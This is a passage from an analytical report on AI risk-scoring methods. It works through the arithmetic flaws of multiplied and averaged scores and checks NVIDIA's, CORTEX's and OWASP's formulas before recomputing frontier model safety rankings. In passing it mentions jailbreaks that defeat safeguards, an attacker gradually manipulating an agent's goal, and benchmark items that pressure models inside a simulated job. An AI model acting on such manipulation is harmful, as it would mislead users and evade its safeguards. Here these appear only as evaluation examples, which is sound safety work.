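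Thomas and colleagues also tested how the ranking changed when they widened or narrowed the bands using a single multiplier. The ranking depended on the multiplier in every case except when they varied the consequence bands under ascending scores. They also wanted to measure how far the scores in the 30 papers distorted the real differences between risks, but none of the papers contained enough numbers for the calculation.

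### Gaps and ties in the risk priority number

The risk priority number is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10, so it ranges from 1 to 1,000, but it can take only 120 different values. In *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), Bowles criticises its gaps, ties and uneven sensitivity to small changes. Shebl, Franklin and Barber set out these objections with figures in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), a study of the method in two English hospitals.

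The three ratings can combine in 1,000 ways, but many combinations have the same product, and 88% of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur. Multiples of 11, for instance, are impossible because no rating is divisible by 11. The highest product is 1,000 and the next is 900, so as *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) points out, no failure can score between 901 and 999. A single step on one rating therefore changes the score by 100 points at the top of the scale, but can change it by as little as one point near the bottom.

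The scores 60, 72 and 120 can each arise in 24 ways. For example, a severity of 2, an occurrence of 6 and a detection rating of 10 give 120, as do a severity of 8, an occurrence of 3 and a detection rating of 5. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) gives a more alarming pair, using the car industry's definitions. A safety hazard that occurs without warning, affects about one vehicle in three and has a moderately high chance of being caught at the design stage scores 10 × 9 × 4 = 360. A fault in fit and finish that is just as common but impossible to catch at that stage also scores 360 (4 × 9 × 10). That is higher than the scores of 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations, though a manager might not think 360 out of 1,000 is urgent.

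The sensitivity problem arises because, when ratings are multiplied, one extra point on a rating adds the product of the other two to the score. A failure rated 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection scores 192, as does one rated 8, 3 and 8. If the severity rating of each rises by one point, the first score rises by 64 to 256 and the second by 24 to 216. An assessor's choice between two adjacent severity levels may therefore move a failure a long way up the list or hardly at all.

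Shorter scales have the same problem. Three ratings from 1 to 5, as in the severity × likelihood × exposure formula used for the chatbot hazards, can be combined in 125 ways but produce only 30 distinct scores. One of Wheeler's clients switched to four levels numbered 1, 3, 6 and 9, which gave 64 combinations but only 16 distinct scores.

Wheeler proposes writing the ratings side by side instead of multiplying them. On five-level scales, a failure with a severity of 5, an occurrence of 2 and a detection rating of 3 gets the code 523. Sorting the codes puts failures in order of severity, then occurrence, then detection. All 125 combinations have different codes, and the method uses only the order of the ratings. But occurrence can never outweigh severity. If 5 means a death and 4 a permanent injury, a death expected once in a billion uses ranks above a permanent injury expected once in a thousand.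 A reader of Wheeler's column raised this objection using ten-level scales, asking whether 811 is really a higher risk than 799.

Another reader defended the multiplied score, arguing that books on the method already tell engineers to act on any failure that endangers life, whatever its score. Under that rule, the score only has to rank the less dangerous failures, so the tie at 360 would matter little. The argument fails if a company ignores the rule and looks only at the score.

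### Exposure counted twice or cut off

A yearly likelihood already reflects exposure, so multiplying it by exposure counts exposure twice and can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X causes 50 serious injuries a year in 10 million uses, and model Y causes 10 a year in 100 million uses. X does five times as much damage. An assessor who multiplies injuries per year by uses per year gets 500 million for X and 1 billion for Y, so Y becomes the priority.

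Assessors can easily count the same factor twice when terms are loosely defined. Krisper lists "exposure" among the names that risk methods use for probability, and exposure can also overlap with severity. If an assessor gives a pathogen the top severity rating because it could kill millions of people, and the top exposure rating because millions could catch it, the assessor has counted the same people twice. If exposure instead means the number of users who might ask for help with the pathogen, the rating could be very low. Both readings are possible unless the scale defines whose exposure it measures.

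Even a published standard can leave ratings open to dispute. ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets engineers rate exposure either by how often a situation occurs or by what share of operating time it takes up. Krisper points out that switching between them can completely change the rating. The rating bands are also vague. One covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more, so it is unclear where six times a year belongs. In a borderline case, a lower rating can move a system down one safety level and halve the development work. Engineers would face a similar choice between frequency and duration when rating an AI agent that runs unattended for days, since it has very few sessions but many hours of operation.

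A top band without an upper limit causes range compression in exposure ratings, just as it does in severity ratings. Suppose the highest exposure rating, 5, covers every service with 10 million users or more. A service with 10 million users and one with a billion then get the same rating. If each user asks 100 questions a year and one answer in 10 million causes a serious injury, the first service causes 100 serious injuries a year and the second causes 10,000.

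The compression can then reverse the ranking. If the larger service causes a fifth as many injuries per answer as the smaller one, it still causes 2,000 injuries a year, 20 times as many. But its likelihood rating might fall from 3 to 2. With a severity of 4 for both, the larger service would score 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 and the smaller one 4 × 3 × 5 = 60. A developer that knows its usage figures can avoid the problem by using them instead of bands.

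### How an average hides a failure

A weighted average lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that this can hide even a complete failure. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a good overall score can conceal that the software regularly drops minus signs. The proof applies to any weighted average of scores from 0 to 1.

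A weighted average can rank a system that fails completely on the critical dimension above one that does not, whichever dimension is critical. If that dimension has weight w, system A, which scores 0 on it and 1 on every other dimension, averages 1 − w. System B, which scores b on every dimension, averages b. A therefore ranks above B whenever 0 < b < 1 − w.

With five equally weighted safety tests, w is 0.2:

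| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Critical test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

More tests make the problem worse. With 20 equally weighted tests, A averages 0.95 and beats a system that scores 0.94 on everything. Giving the critical test more weight helps but can't rule out the reversal. At a weight of 0.5, A averages 0.5 and still beats a system that scores 0.45 on everything. But that system is poor too, so it is less obvious that A should rank below it.

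The proof shows that such pairs can exist but doesn't establish how common they are. If systems that do well on most safety tests also tend to do well on the critical one, the average would rarely mislead anyone. Lonkar accepts composite scores only for ranking systems that have already met a separate limit on each critical type of error. For example, a hard gate of 0.5 on the critical test would exclude A before anyone calculated an average.

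Such a gate is useful only with enough test cases. Lonkar recommends comparing the limit with an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of with the observed rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 2,995 independent trials without an error.

### What the geometric mean and the maximum hide

Designers who want less compensation often turn to the geometric mean or to the worst single result. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, compared 13 methods on invented data for ten countries. Each country had scores from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, for carbon emissions, material use, life expectancy, education and income. Several of the methods belong to one family:

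M = (Σ w x^p / Σ w)^(1/p)

Here x stands for the scores and w for their weights. The power p sets how much a good score can offset a bad one. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches zero it gives the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it gives the minimum. As p rises without limit it gives the maximum. Four of the countries show the effect, with equal weights:

| Country | The five scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
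|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.97, 0.94, 0.95, 0.98, 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| D | 0.53, 0.48, 0.84, 0.80, 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| C | 0, 0, 0.74, 0.70, 0.93 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| J | 0.66, 0.52, 0.42, 0.40, 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The arithmetic mean puts C above J even though C has two zeros, while the geometric mean and the minimum put J above C. But the minimum also puts D above E, although E is far better on four of the five scores and its lowest score is only slightly below D's. C ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the method, and one method with a veto on poor environmental scores excluded it. Countries with even scores changed rank much less, so the choice of rule matters most for cases with uneven scores.

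The geometric mean limits compensation in this table only because high scores are good. With hazard ratings, where high scores are bad, it increases compensation. A model rated 5 for biological risk and 1 each for fraud and privacy has an arithmetic mean of 2.33 and a geometric mean of 1.71, so the geometric mean makes the serious risk less visible. An evaluator who borrows the method from a wellbeing index needs to check whether high scores are good or bad. Within a single hazard, the effect can be legitimate because a very low likelihood reduces expected harm. It makes no sense across separate hazards, because a low privacy risk doesn't reduce a biological one.

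Another problem with products and geometric means is that a single zero makes the whole score zero. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, tested several formulas on eight fictional suppliers after rescaling each criterion so that the worst supplier scored zero. Five of the eight were the worst on some criterion, so all five got a weighted product of zero, even though their weighted averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. One of the five had the highest cost, 88, while a supplier with a cost of 82 got a rescaled cost score of 0.12 and came second overall. Being the worst in a group doesn't justify the same response as being unacceptable, even if both are scored as zero.

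Taking the maximum of the hazard ratings scores a model by its worst result. This prevents a low privacy risk from offsetting a high biological one, but it hides the number of serious problems. A model with one harm rated 4 and four rated 1 scores the same as a model with five harms rated 4. If the second model's developer fixes four of the five problems, the score doesn't change. Adding tests can raise the maximum but can't lower it, so a developer that tests for more harms may look worse than one that tests for fewer.

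The review by da Silva Vieira and colleagues includes a compromise that averages the weakest score with the mean. The equivalent for hazards averages the highest score with the mean, which gives the two models 2.8 and 4. This restores the difference between them but again lets low scores partly offset a high one.

### How a third model reverses the first two

Before averaging tests that use different units, an evaluator has to put them on a common scale. The usual method is min-max normalisation, which Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe as the most common approach:

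rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The best system on each test gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the highest and lowest scores come from the systems in the comparison, adding or removing a system can change everyone else's results. Here models X, Y and Z take two safety tests marked out of 100, where higher is safer:

| Model | Test 1 (weight 0.6) | Test 2 (weight 0.4) | Composite with X and Y only | Composite with Z added |
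|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Y | 80 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Z | 40 | 60 | – | 0 |

With only two models, X gets 1 on the first test and 0 on the second, for a composite of 0.6, and Y's composite is 0.4. Now add a third model, Z. It is no better than X or Y on either test, so adding it should not affect the choice between them. But it widens the range of scores on the first test from 10 points to 50. Y's 80 on that test becomes (80 − 40)/50 = 0.8 instead of 0, and its composite rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88.

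The ranking reverses because adding Z makes each point on the first test count for less relative to a point on the second, even though the stated weights stay the same. Before Z was added, a point on the first test was worth 0.6/10 = 0.06, so X's ten-point lead was worth 0.6. With Z included, a point is worth 0.6/50 = 0.012, and the same lead is worth only 0.12. Y's 20-point lead on the second test is worth 0.4 in both cases.

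The same reversal can happen when a leaderboard removes an old model. If all the models have the same score on a test, the formula divides by zero. Edalatpanah drops such a test and shares its weight among the others. This makes sense for ranking, but a test every model fails disappears from the result.

Fixed endpoints prevent the reversal. If both tests always run from 0 to 100, X scores 0.78 and Y scores 0.80 whether or not Z is included. But the order still depends on the endpoints. If the evaluator decides that 50 is the lowest meaningful score on the first test, X scores 0.72 and Y scores 0.68. Someone has to justify the endpoints by what the scores mean for safety, just as someone has to justify the weights.

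Other forms of rescaling have the same weakness. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives priorities from comparisons between options and rescales them to add up to one. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) gives an example in which option A has a priority of 0.60 and B has 0.40. Adding a clearly inferior option C changes the priorities to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, so B overtakes A. Adding a near copy of an existing option can also reverse the ranking.

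### Why a weight differs from influence

A test's published weight sets how much one point on that test counts relative to a point on another. The test's effect on the ranking also depends on how widely the systems' scores on it vary, so a test with a weight of 20% does not necessarily decide a fifth of the ranking.

A hypothetical composite gives equal weight to a biosecurity test and a politeness test. Most models score between 97 and 99 on biosecurity, with a standard deviation of 1 point, while their politeness scores have a standard deviation of 10. If the two scores are uncorrelated, each contributes to the composite's variance in proportion to the square of its standard deviation, so politeness accounts for 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance.

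Paruolo and colleagues measure a variable's influence as the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if that variable were the same for everyone. In their example, a university dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated and have variances of 7, 1 and 1, publications have an influence of 7/9, or 0.78. The paper mistakenly gives 0.016 for each of the other two. Its formula gives 1/9, or 0.11, and with that value the three shares add up to one, as they must when the variables are uncorrelated.

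Giving all the variables the same variance doesn't solve the problem if some of them are correlated. If the dean equalizes the variances but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, those two each have an influence of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for publications. The figures add up to more than one because the correlated variables share some of their influence. The same thing would happen if an AI evaluator averaged one privacy test with two similar jailbreak tests, which measure how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards. The composite would mostly reflect jailbreak resistance, even though the three tests had equal weights.

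In some real indexes, an indicator's stated weight differs from its actual influence on the score. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence. The 2009 Human Development Index, which compares countries on health, education and income, gave its four indicators weights from 11% to 33%, yet all four had roughly equal influence because they were strongly correlated. The Sustainable Society Index gave the same weight to two groups of indicators, "Sustainable use of resources" and "Sustainable World". Holding the first constant would have removed about two thirds of the variance in the index, while holding the second constant would have removed less than a tenth.

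Changing the weights may not close the gap. Paruolo and colleagues calculated which weights would give each variable its stated importance. Four of the five indexes they examined this way would have needed a negative weight for at least one variable, so a better result on that variable would have lowered the total. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with positive weights, which were 0.16 and 0.41 for the two groups that were supposed to count equally.

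Low influence is sometimes appropriate. If every model is equally good at refusing biosecurity requests, the biosecurity test shouldn't affect their order. A new model that scored 40 on it would still lose a great deal in the composite. The test's weight affects how much that model would lose, while its influence describes the existing group, so publishing both would give readers more information than publishing either alone. Dividing each test's scores by their standard deviation would equalise the variances, but it would also magnify a difference between 98 and 99 that might be due to chance, and it would make the scores depend on the comparison set again.

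### Why hazards with a shared cause don't simply add up

A model's overall score is often the sum of its scores for separate hazards. If those scores are ordinal ratings, the sum has no clear meaning. Expected harms measured in real units can be added, even when the hazards are correlated, as long as no harm is counted twice and the damage from each hazard doesn't depend on the others. But the total doesn't show how likely the hazards are to occur together.

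An AI model might pose three hazards (help with fraud, with malware and with extortion), each with a 10% chance per year of causing $100 million in damage. The hazards could be independent, or all three could occur if someone discovers a single jailbreak that defeats the model's safeguards, and none otherwise.

| Result over one year | Independent hazards | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 72.9% | 90% |
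| $100 million | 24.3% | 0% |
| $200 million | 2.7% | 0% |
| $300 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected damage | $30 million | $30 million |

The shared cause makes the worst result 100 times as likely without changing the expected damage. A company that could survive a loss of $200 million but not one of $300 million would have a 0.1% chance of failure if the hazards are independent and a 10% chance if they share a cause. Adding the probabilities gives 30%, which overstates the chance of any damage in both cases. That chance is 27.1% if the hazards are independent and 10% if they share a cause.

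Krisper notes that a sound measure of risk should be subadditive, meaning that the risk of two events together is at most the sum of their separate risks. The combined risk should be less than the sum when the events overlap. If an assessor records the same stolen savings under both "fraud" and "privacy", the total counts the loss twice.

However, some events do more harm together than the total they would do separately. Suppose that a cyberattack on hospitals and an epidemic would each kill 100 people on their own, but 500 if they happened together, because patients could not get treatment. Each has a 10% chance in a given year. Adding their expected harms gives 20 deaths a year. The true figure is 23 if the two events are independent and 50 if one cause always produces both.

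When several hazards share a cause, assessors can start from the cause instead of the type of harm. For each cause, such as a jailbreak or the theft of a model, they estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do across all the hazards. This changes which safeguards look worthwhile. Suppose one jailbreak contributes to three hazards, and the expected damage from each is $10 million a year. A $20 million repair that eliminates the jailbreak for a year costs more than the expected damage from any one hazard, but less than the $30 million in total damage it would prevent.

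## Published AI risk formulas checked by arithmetic

When a risk score comes with a complete formula, anyone can work out every result it can produce. Three public formulas for AI risk allow this: NVIDIA's framework for frontier AI, an academic method called CORTEX, and a scoring system for AI agents from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The arithmetic doesn't show how each formula's owner uses the results or how often staff overrule them.

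### NVIDIA's scale from 1 to 64

NVIDIA is best known for its chips but also releases AI models. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe a company framework that applies from August 2025. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time, but planned to use the framework to identify dangerous capabilities in its advanced models. Engineers score each hazard with this formula:

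risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The first term is likelihood, the second is severity and the third is what NVIDIA calls observability. Higher ratings are always worse, so a detectability rating of 2 means a hazard is very hard to detect.

| Factor | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
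| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent faults 2 |
| Predictability | Localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Frequency has four possible ratings and each of the other four factors has three, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 rating profiles. They produce only 36 distinct scores, because many profiles have the same product. Multiplying also leaves gaps between scores, and the four highest are 64, 48, 40 and 36. Only 18 of the 324 profiles score higher than 32, although 32 looks middling because it is half the maximum.

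The most common score is 9, which 24 profiles share. One of them is a permanent, rapid, latent and uniform hazard with a very low probability (1 × 3 × 3). Another is a transient, rapid, easily detectable and uniform hazard with a high probability (4 × 1.5 × 1.5).

NVIDIA's assessment template gives a disinformation hazard an initial score of 49, which the formula cannot produce. The nearest possible score is 48, and the 49 may be just a placeholder. The score falls to 5 after three controls: blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and watermarking the output. To get from 48 to 5, these controls would have to cut the hazard's frequency from high to very low, slow its onset and make it easier to detect.

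A more serious problem is that the severity term doesn't measure the size of the harm. It covers how long the harm lasts and how quickly it starts, but not how many people it affects or how badly. Here is one plausible way to rate two invented hazards:

| Hazard | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI help leads to a pandemic | 1 | 2 + 0.5 | 2 + 2 | 10 |
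| An AI agent deletes one user's photos | 2 | 2 + 2 | 0.5 + 2 | 20 |

The deleted photos score twice as high as the pandemic, partly because of frequency. The photos also have a higher severity term, 4 against 2.5, because a deletion is instantaneous and an epidemic builds gradually. If both hazards had a very low probability, they would tie at 10.

A hazard with a very low probability can never score above 16, whatever its consequences. A low ceiling for rare hazards can be reasonable, but the formula has no higher severity rating to offset the low probability of a hazard that could kill millions of people. The formula also reduces the score for rare hazards too little when the harms are equal. A high-probability hazard scores only four times as much as an otherwise identical very-low-probability one, even if it is a million times as likely.

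The third term, observability, allows another kind of compensation. If a watermark makes disinformation easily detectable instead of latent, while its spread remains random, this term falls from 4 to 2.5 and the score falls by 37.5%. Reducing frequency from high to medium cuts the score by only 25%. Yet a watermark prevents harm only if someone checks for it and acts on the result, while producing less disinformation prevents harm without either step.

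### Why NVIDIA uses a common scale, and what limits it

NVIDIA has a practical reason for using a single scale. Simkin and colleagues argue that people perceive risk differently, so knowing the exact quantity of one risk is of little use to engineers. They find it far more useful to compare relative levels across models and types of risk, because mitigation involves trade-offs, such as a change that improves privacy but might make a product less safe. This resembles Fine's view that a score is useful only for comparison. However, the lack of a measure of size matters most when comparing a privacy hazard with a biological one.

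NVIDIA uses a separate preliminary screen, not the 1–64 score, to decide how closely to review a model. The screen rates the model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, then takes the highest of the three ratings. A text generator (2) for use in healthcare (3) that acts autonomously under human oversight (4) gets a 4, where an average would give 3. At level 4, a business unit leader must approve a detailed assessment, and at level 5, where frontier models start, an independent committee must approve it.

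Ordinary safeguards don't lower the preliminary rating. NVIDIA can lower it by restricting what the model is used for, but only if it has tested the model under those conditions and technically prevents other uses. A low score for individual hazards therefore can't exempt a frontier model from committee review. This removes some of the danger of compensation, although the scores could still mislead the committee.

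How engineers choose the ratings remains unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, which rates AI risk management, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, and their thresholds often used subjective words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. NVIDIA's rating table also gives no figures for "medium" or "high" probability and doesn't specify whether the probability is per use or per period.

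Outsiders can check the multiplication but not the ratings that go into it, and one disputed rating can change the score substantially. If every other factor is at its maximum, moving frequency from medium to high raises the score from 48 to 64. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their review covers only what companies have written down, so NVIDIA may have internal instructions that settle such cases.

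### How CORTEX adds context to a hazard

CORTEX scores 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, from leaked personal data to manipulated prompts. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, designed it in five layers. The first combines likelihood with severity, which they call impact. The next three add ratings for context and governance, for technical exposure, and for the deployment environment and remaining risk. The fifth runs simulations to show how uncertain the result is. The basic formula is a weighted average:

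score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

U is the likelihood–severity term. Both ratings run from 0 to 5, so their product is at most 25. Dividing it by 25 gives a number x from 0 to 1, and U = 1 − e^(−3x). The other five terms are modifiers, which have these default values for a general-purpose chatbot:

| Term | What it rates | Weight | Chatbot value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
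| U | Likelihood and severity | 0.35 | 0 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.333 |
| C | Sensitivity of the users and setting | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.105 |
| G | Regulation and oversight | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.113 |
| T | Technical exposure | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| E | Exposure through deployment, such as public access | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| R | Risk remaining after safeguards | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 |

The modifiers alone add up to 0.4375, so a chatbot hazard with zero likelihood still scores 0.438. One with the worst possible likelihood and severity scores 0.770. CORTEX labels scores below 0.30 as Minimal, from 0.30 as Low, from 0.50 as Moderate, from 0.70 as High and from 0.85 as Critical. Under these settings, no chatbot hazard can be rated Minimal or Critical.

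The defaults for other systems move the whole range up or down:

| System | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | 0.358 (Low) | 0.690 (Moderate) |
| General-purpose chatbot | 0.438 (Low) | 0.770 (High) |
| Essay grader | 0.503 (Moderate) | 0.835 (High) |
| Recruitment algorithm | 0.530 (Moderate) | 0.863 (Critical) |
| Healthcare diagnostic assistant | 0.563 (Moderate) | 0.895 (Critical) |
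| Public facial recognition | 0.595 (Moderate) | 0.928 (Critical) |

The modifiers can outweigh the hazard. A facial recognition hazard with zero likelihood scores 0.595 and ranks above a hazard in an internal research model with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 3, which scores 0.589. Context should influence a risk score, because the same fault can do more damage in a hospital than in a laboratory. But public access increases the harm from a fault only if the fault can occur. Multiplying by exposure in real units would reflect this, while adding exposure gives every hazard in a public system a minimum score.

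The modifiers had no influence on how the 29 groups ranked within one system, because Muhammad and colleagues applied the same chatbot values to every group. Although the modifiers had 65% of the weight, the groups rank exactly as they would by likelihood × severity. The modifiers only changed which tier each group fell into.

The transformation from x to U also works against its stated purpose, which is to make scores rise disproportionately for the most serious combinations. The curve flattens towards the top. When the product of likelihood and severity rises from 3 to 8, the score increases by 0.110, but when it rises from 20 to 25, the score increases by only 0.014. Muhammad and colleagues suggest replacing the 3 in the formula with a larger number for cautious fields such as healthcare, which would bring the highest scores even closer together.

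### Where CORTEX's ratings come from

CORTEX derives likelihood from the number of reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Its likelihood score is therefore a ranking by report count, not a probability per use or per period. Muhammad and colleagues write that they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of 29 groups, but the counts in their table add up to 624. Their rule gives a likelihood of 5 to the top quarter of groups, which would be seven groups, but only three have a 5.

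Two groups have a likelihood of zero even though the table lists incidents for both. "UI-induced overtrust", in which an interface makes users trust an AI too much, has two incidents and a severity of 2, while "Feedback loop abuse" has three incidents and a severity of 4. Both score 0.438, despite the difference in severity.

The governance modifier can also penalise good management. Its suggested values are higher for companies whose AI management is externally audited than for those that only document their processes. Improving a company's oversight rating from 0.80 to 0.95 would add 0.0225 to its risk score. A high rating should raise the score if it means that regulators consider the use dangerous, but the same scale also measures how well the company governs its systems.

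### Why the simulated spreads are so narrow

Muhammad and colleagues simulated ten of the 29 groups, varying the inputs 1,000 times for each. The resulting scores had standard deviations between 0.011 and 0.015. They look this precise mostly because the simulation allowed the inputs to vary only slightly. Likelihood and severity could vary by at most 10% in either direction, and the five modifiers had standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.05.

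Averaging then shrinks the variation. Context, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.03 and a weight of 0.15, so it contributed 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.0045. If the five modifiers vary independently, their contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.0045² + 0.003² + 0.005² + 0.003² + 0.006²) ≈ 0.010

This accounts for nearly all of the 0.011 reported for the two groups with zero likelihood, where nothing else could vary. If the errors moved together, for instance because one assessor was too lenient on every modifier, the standard deviation would be the sum of their individual contributions, 0.0215, which is about twice as large.

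A disagreement about a single rating has a much larger effect. Failures to pass a decision from an AI to a human are rated 1 for likelihood and 3 for severity, which gives a score of 0.543. Changing the likelihood to 0 lowers the score to 0.438, and changing it to 2 raises the score to 0.617. That range of 0.179 is about twelve times the reported standard deviation of 0.015, and it includes the boundary between Low and Moderate. An error of one point is modest for a rating based on ten reported incidents.

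Muhammad and colleagues use the 90th percentile of the simulated scores to indicate "tail risk". Discriminatory outcomes, the group with the highest score, have a 90th percentile of 0.783 and a median of 0.769. But the simulation varies ratings, not the number of people harmed, so its upper end doesn't describe an unusually bad year. Nor does the simulation account for a catastrophe that would harm a million times as many people as a typical incident.

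One reported finding also conflicts with the formula. Muhammad and colleagues report that, for missing audit trails, lowering the residual risk modifier from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score by 0.02 to 0.03 in many runs. But the modifier has a positive weight of 0.15, so this change should lower the score by 0.0075. They seem to have treated a low value as a sign of weak safeguards here, although their definitions give weak safeguards a high value.

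### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's system is for security flaws in AI agents, which pursue goals and use tools with limited supervision. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026. It starts with a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. It then adds an "uplift" for the agent's abilities:

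uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum/10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up scores for ten characteristics, including autonomy, tool access, long-term memory and how hard the agent's decisions are to trace. Each scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if full. The threat multiplier is 1 for a flaw under active attack, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

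OWASP describes an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier", but the formula doesn't multiply the original score. It moves the score part of the way towards 10. If a stands for the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier, the score before mitigation is:

(1 − a) × CVSS + a × 10

This is a weighted average of the flaw's severity and the number 10. When every factor is at its maximum and the flaw is under active attack, the weight on 10, a, equals 1, so the flaw scores 10 regardless of its severity.

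In the ten worked examples, the formula compresses the range of scores. The CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and fall into all four bands from Low to Critical, while the final scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. The largest increase is for an attacker who gradually changes an online assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, and a factor sum of 6.5 adds (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, for a total of 7.1. In the same scenario, a CVSS score of zero would become 6.3.

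OWASP concludes from such cases that the company should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory when the uplift is much larger than the original score. This is sensible, and the factor ratings show which characteristics to look at first.

The formula also doesn't account for the number of victims. An example in which someone uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive scores 9.3, while one in which false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply scores 9.2. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within the same band as equivalent, so nobody should prioritise the extortion because of the extra 0.1. But it is still strange to treat a threat to one executive as equivalent to a threat to a whole city.

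That advice comes from OWASP's own warning that the scores are ordinal. OWASP tells users to interpret results by band and says "Do not average scores across findings". The warning should also apply to the inputs, since the formula adds up ratings and nobody has shown that "partial" is exactly half of "full". Even the bands depend on the number assigned to "partial". If it were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the water supply's factor sum would fall from 7.5 to 6.75 and its score from 9.2 to 8.9, which would move it from Critical to High.

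Relabelling also affects the order. OWASP notes that its formula can rank findings in a substantially different order from CVSS. In the ten examples, only one pair changes places. A failure that spreads between agents overtakes the deepfake, 9.4 to 9.3. If "partial" counts as 0.25, the deepfake is ahead again, 9.2 to 9.1.

The mitigation factor caps the score at 10 × 0.67 = 6.7 when safeguards are strong, so every flaw is then Medium or lower, even one that attackers are already exploiting in a fully autonomous agent. With partial safeguards the cap is 8.3, so no flaw can be Critical. The goal manipulation flaw scores 7.1 without safeguards, so it would rank above any flaw with strong safeguards.

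A large reduction may be right if the safeguards work, and OWASP requires evidence that they are validated and consistently enforced before an assessor can use 0.67. OWASP calls the figure provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments. Until then, if an assessor rates both as strong, a safeguard that stops nine attacks in ten gets the same one-third reduction as one that stops all but one in a million.

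## Rankings of frontier models and developers recomputed

A formula that can misrank models may not do so in practice. Some organisations publish the separate results behind their rankings, so anyone can combine them with a different formula and count how many models change places. Most pairs of models keep their order. Those that swap were usually almost tied, but a few include a model with very uneven results, which its total doesn't show.

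### Average and worst-case scores for 18 models

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the Systemic Risk Index, hosted by the group EuroSafeAI. The index uses 1,188 items selected from 19 public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and sorted into four risks from the EU's Code of Practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

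Models may have memorised public test questions, so the index counts only altered versions of each item. Four of the alterations change the wording, the level of formality or the framing, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. A fifth places the request in a simulated job, with instructions, documents and pressure to finish the task. The average score gives half the weight to the first four alterations together and half to the simulated job. The worst-case score is the average of each item's lowest result.

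Every model does worse under the second rule. The drop ranges from 14.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 36.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The order hardly changes, though. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, and only five of those pairs swap:

| Ahead on average | Ahead in the worst case | Lead on average | Lead in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | GPT-oss-120b | 0.18 | 0.59 |
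| GLM 5 | Grok 4.3 | 1.60 | 0.47 |
| GLM 5.2 | Grok 4.5 | 2.31 | 1.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 31B | 0.07 | 14.45 |
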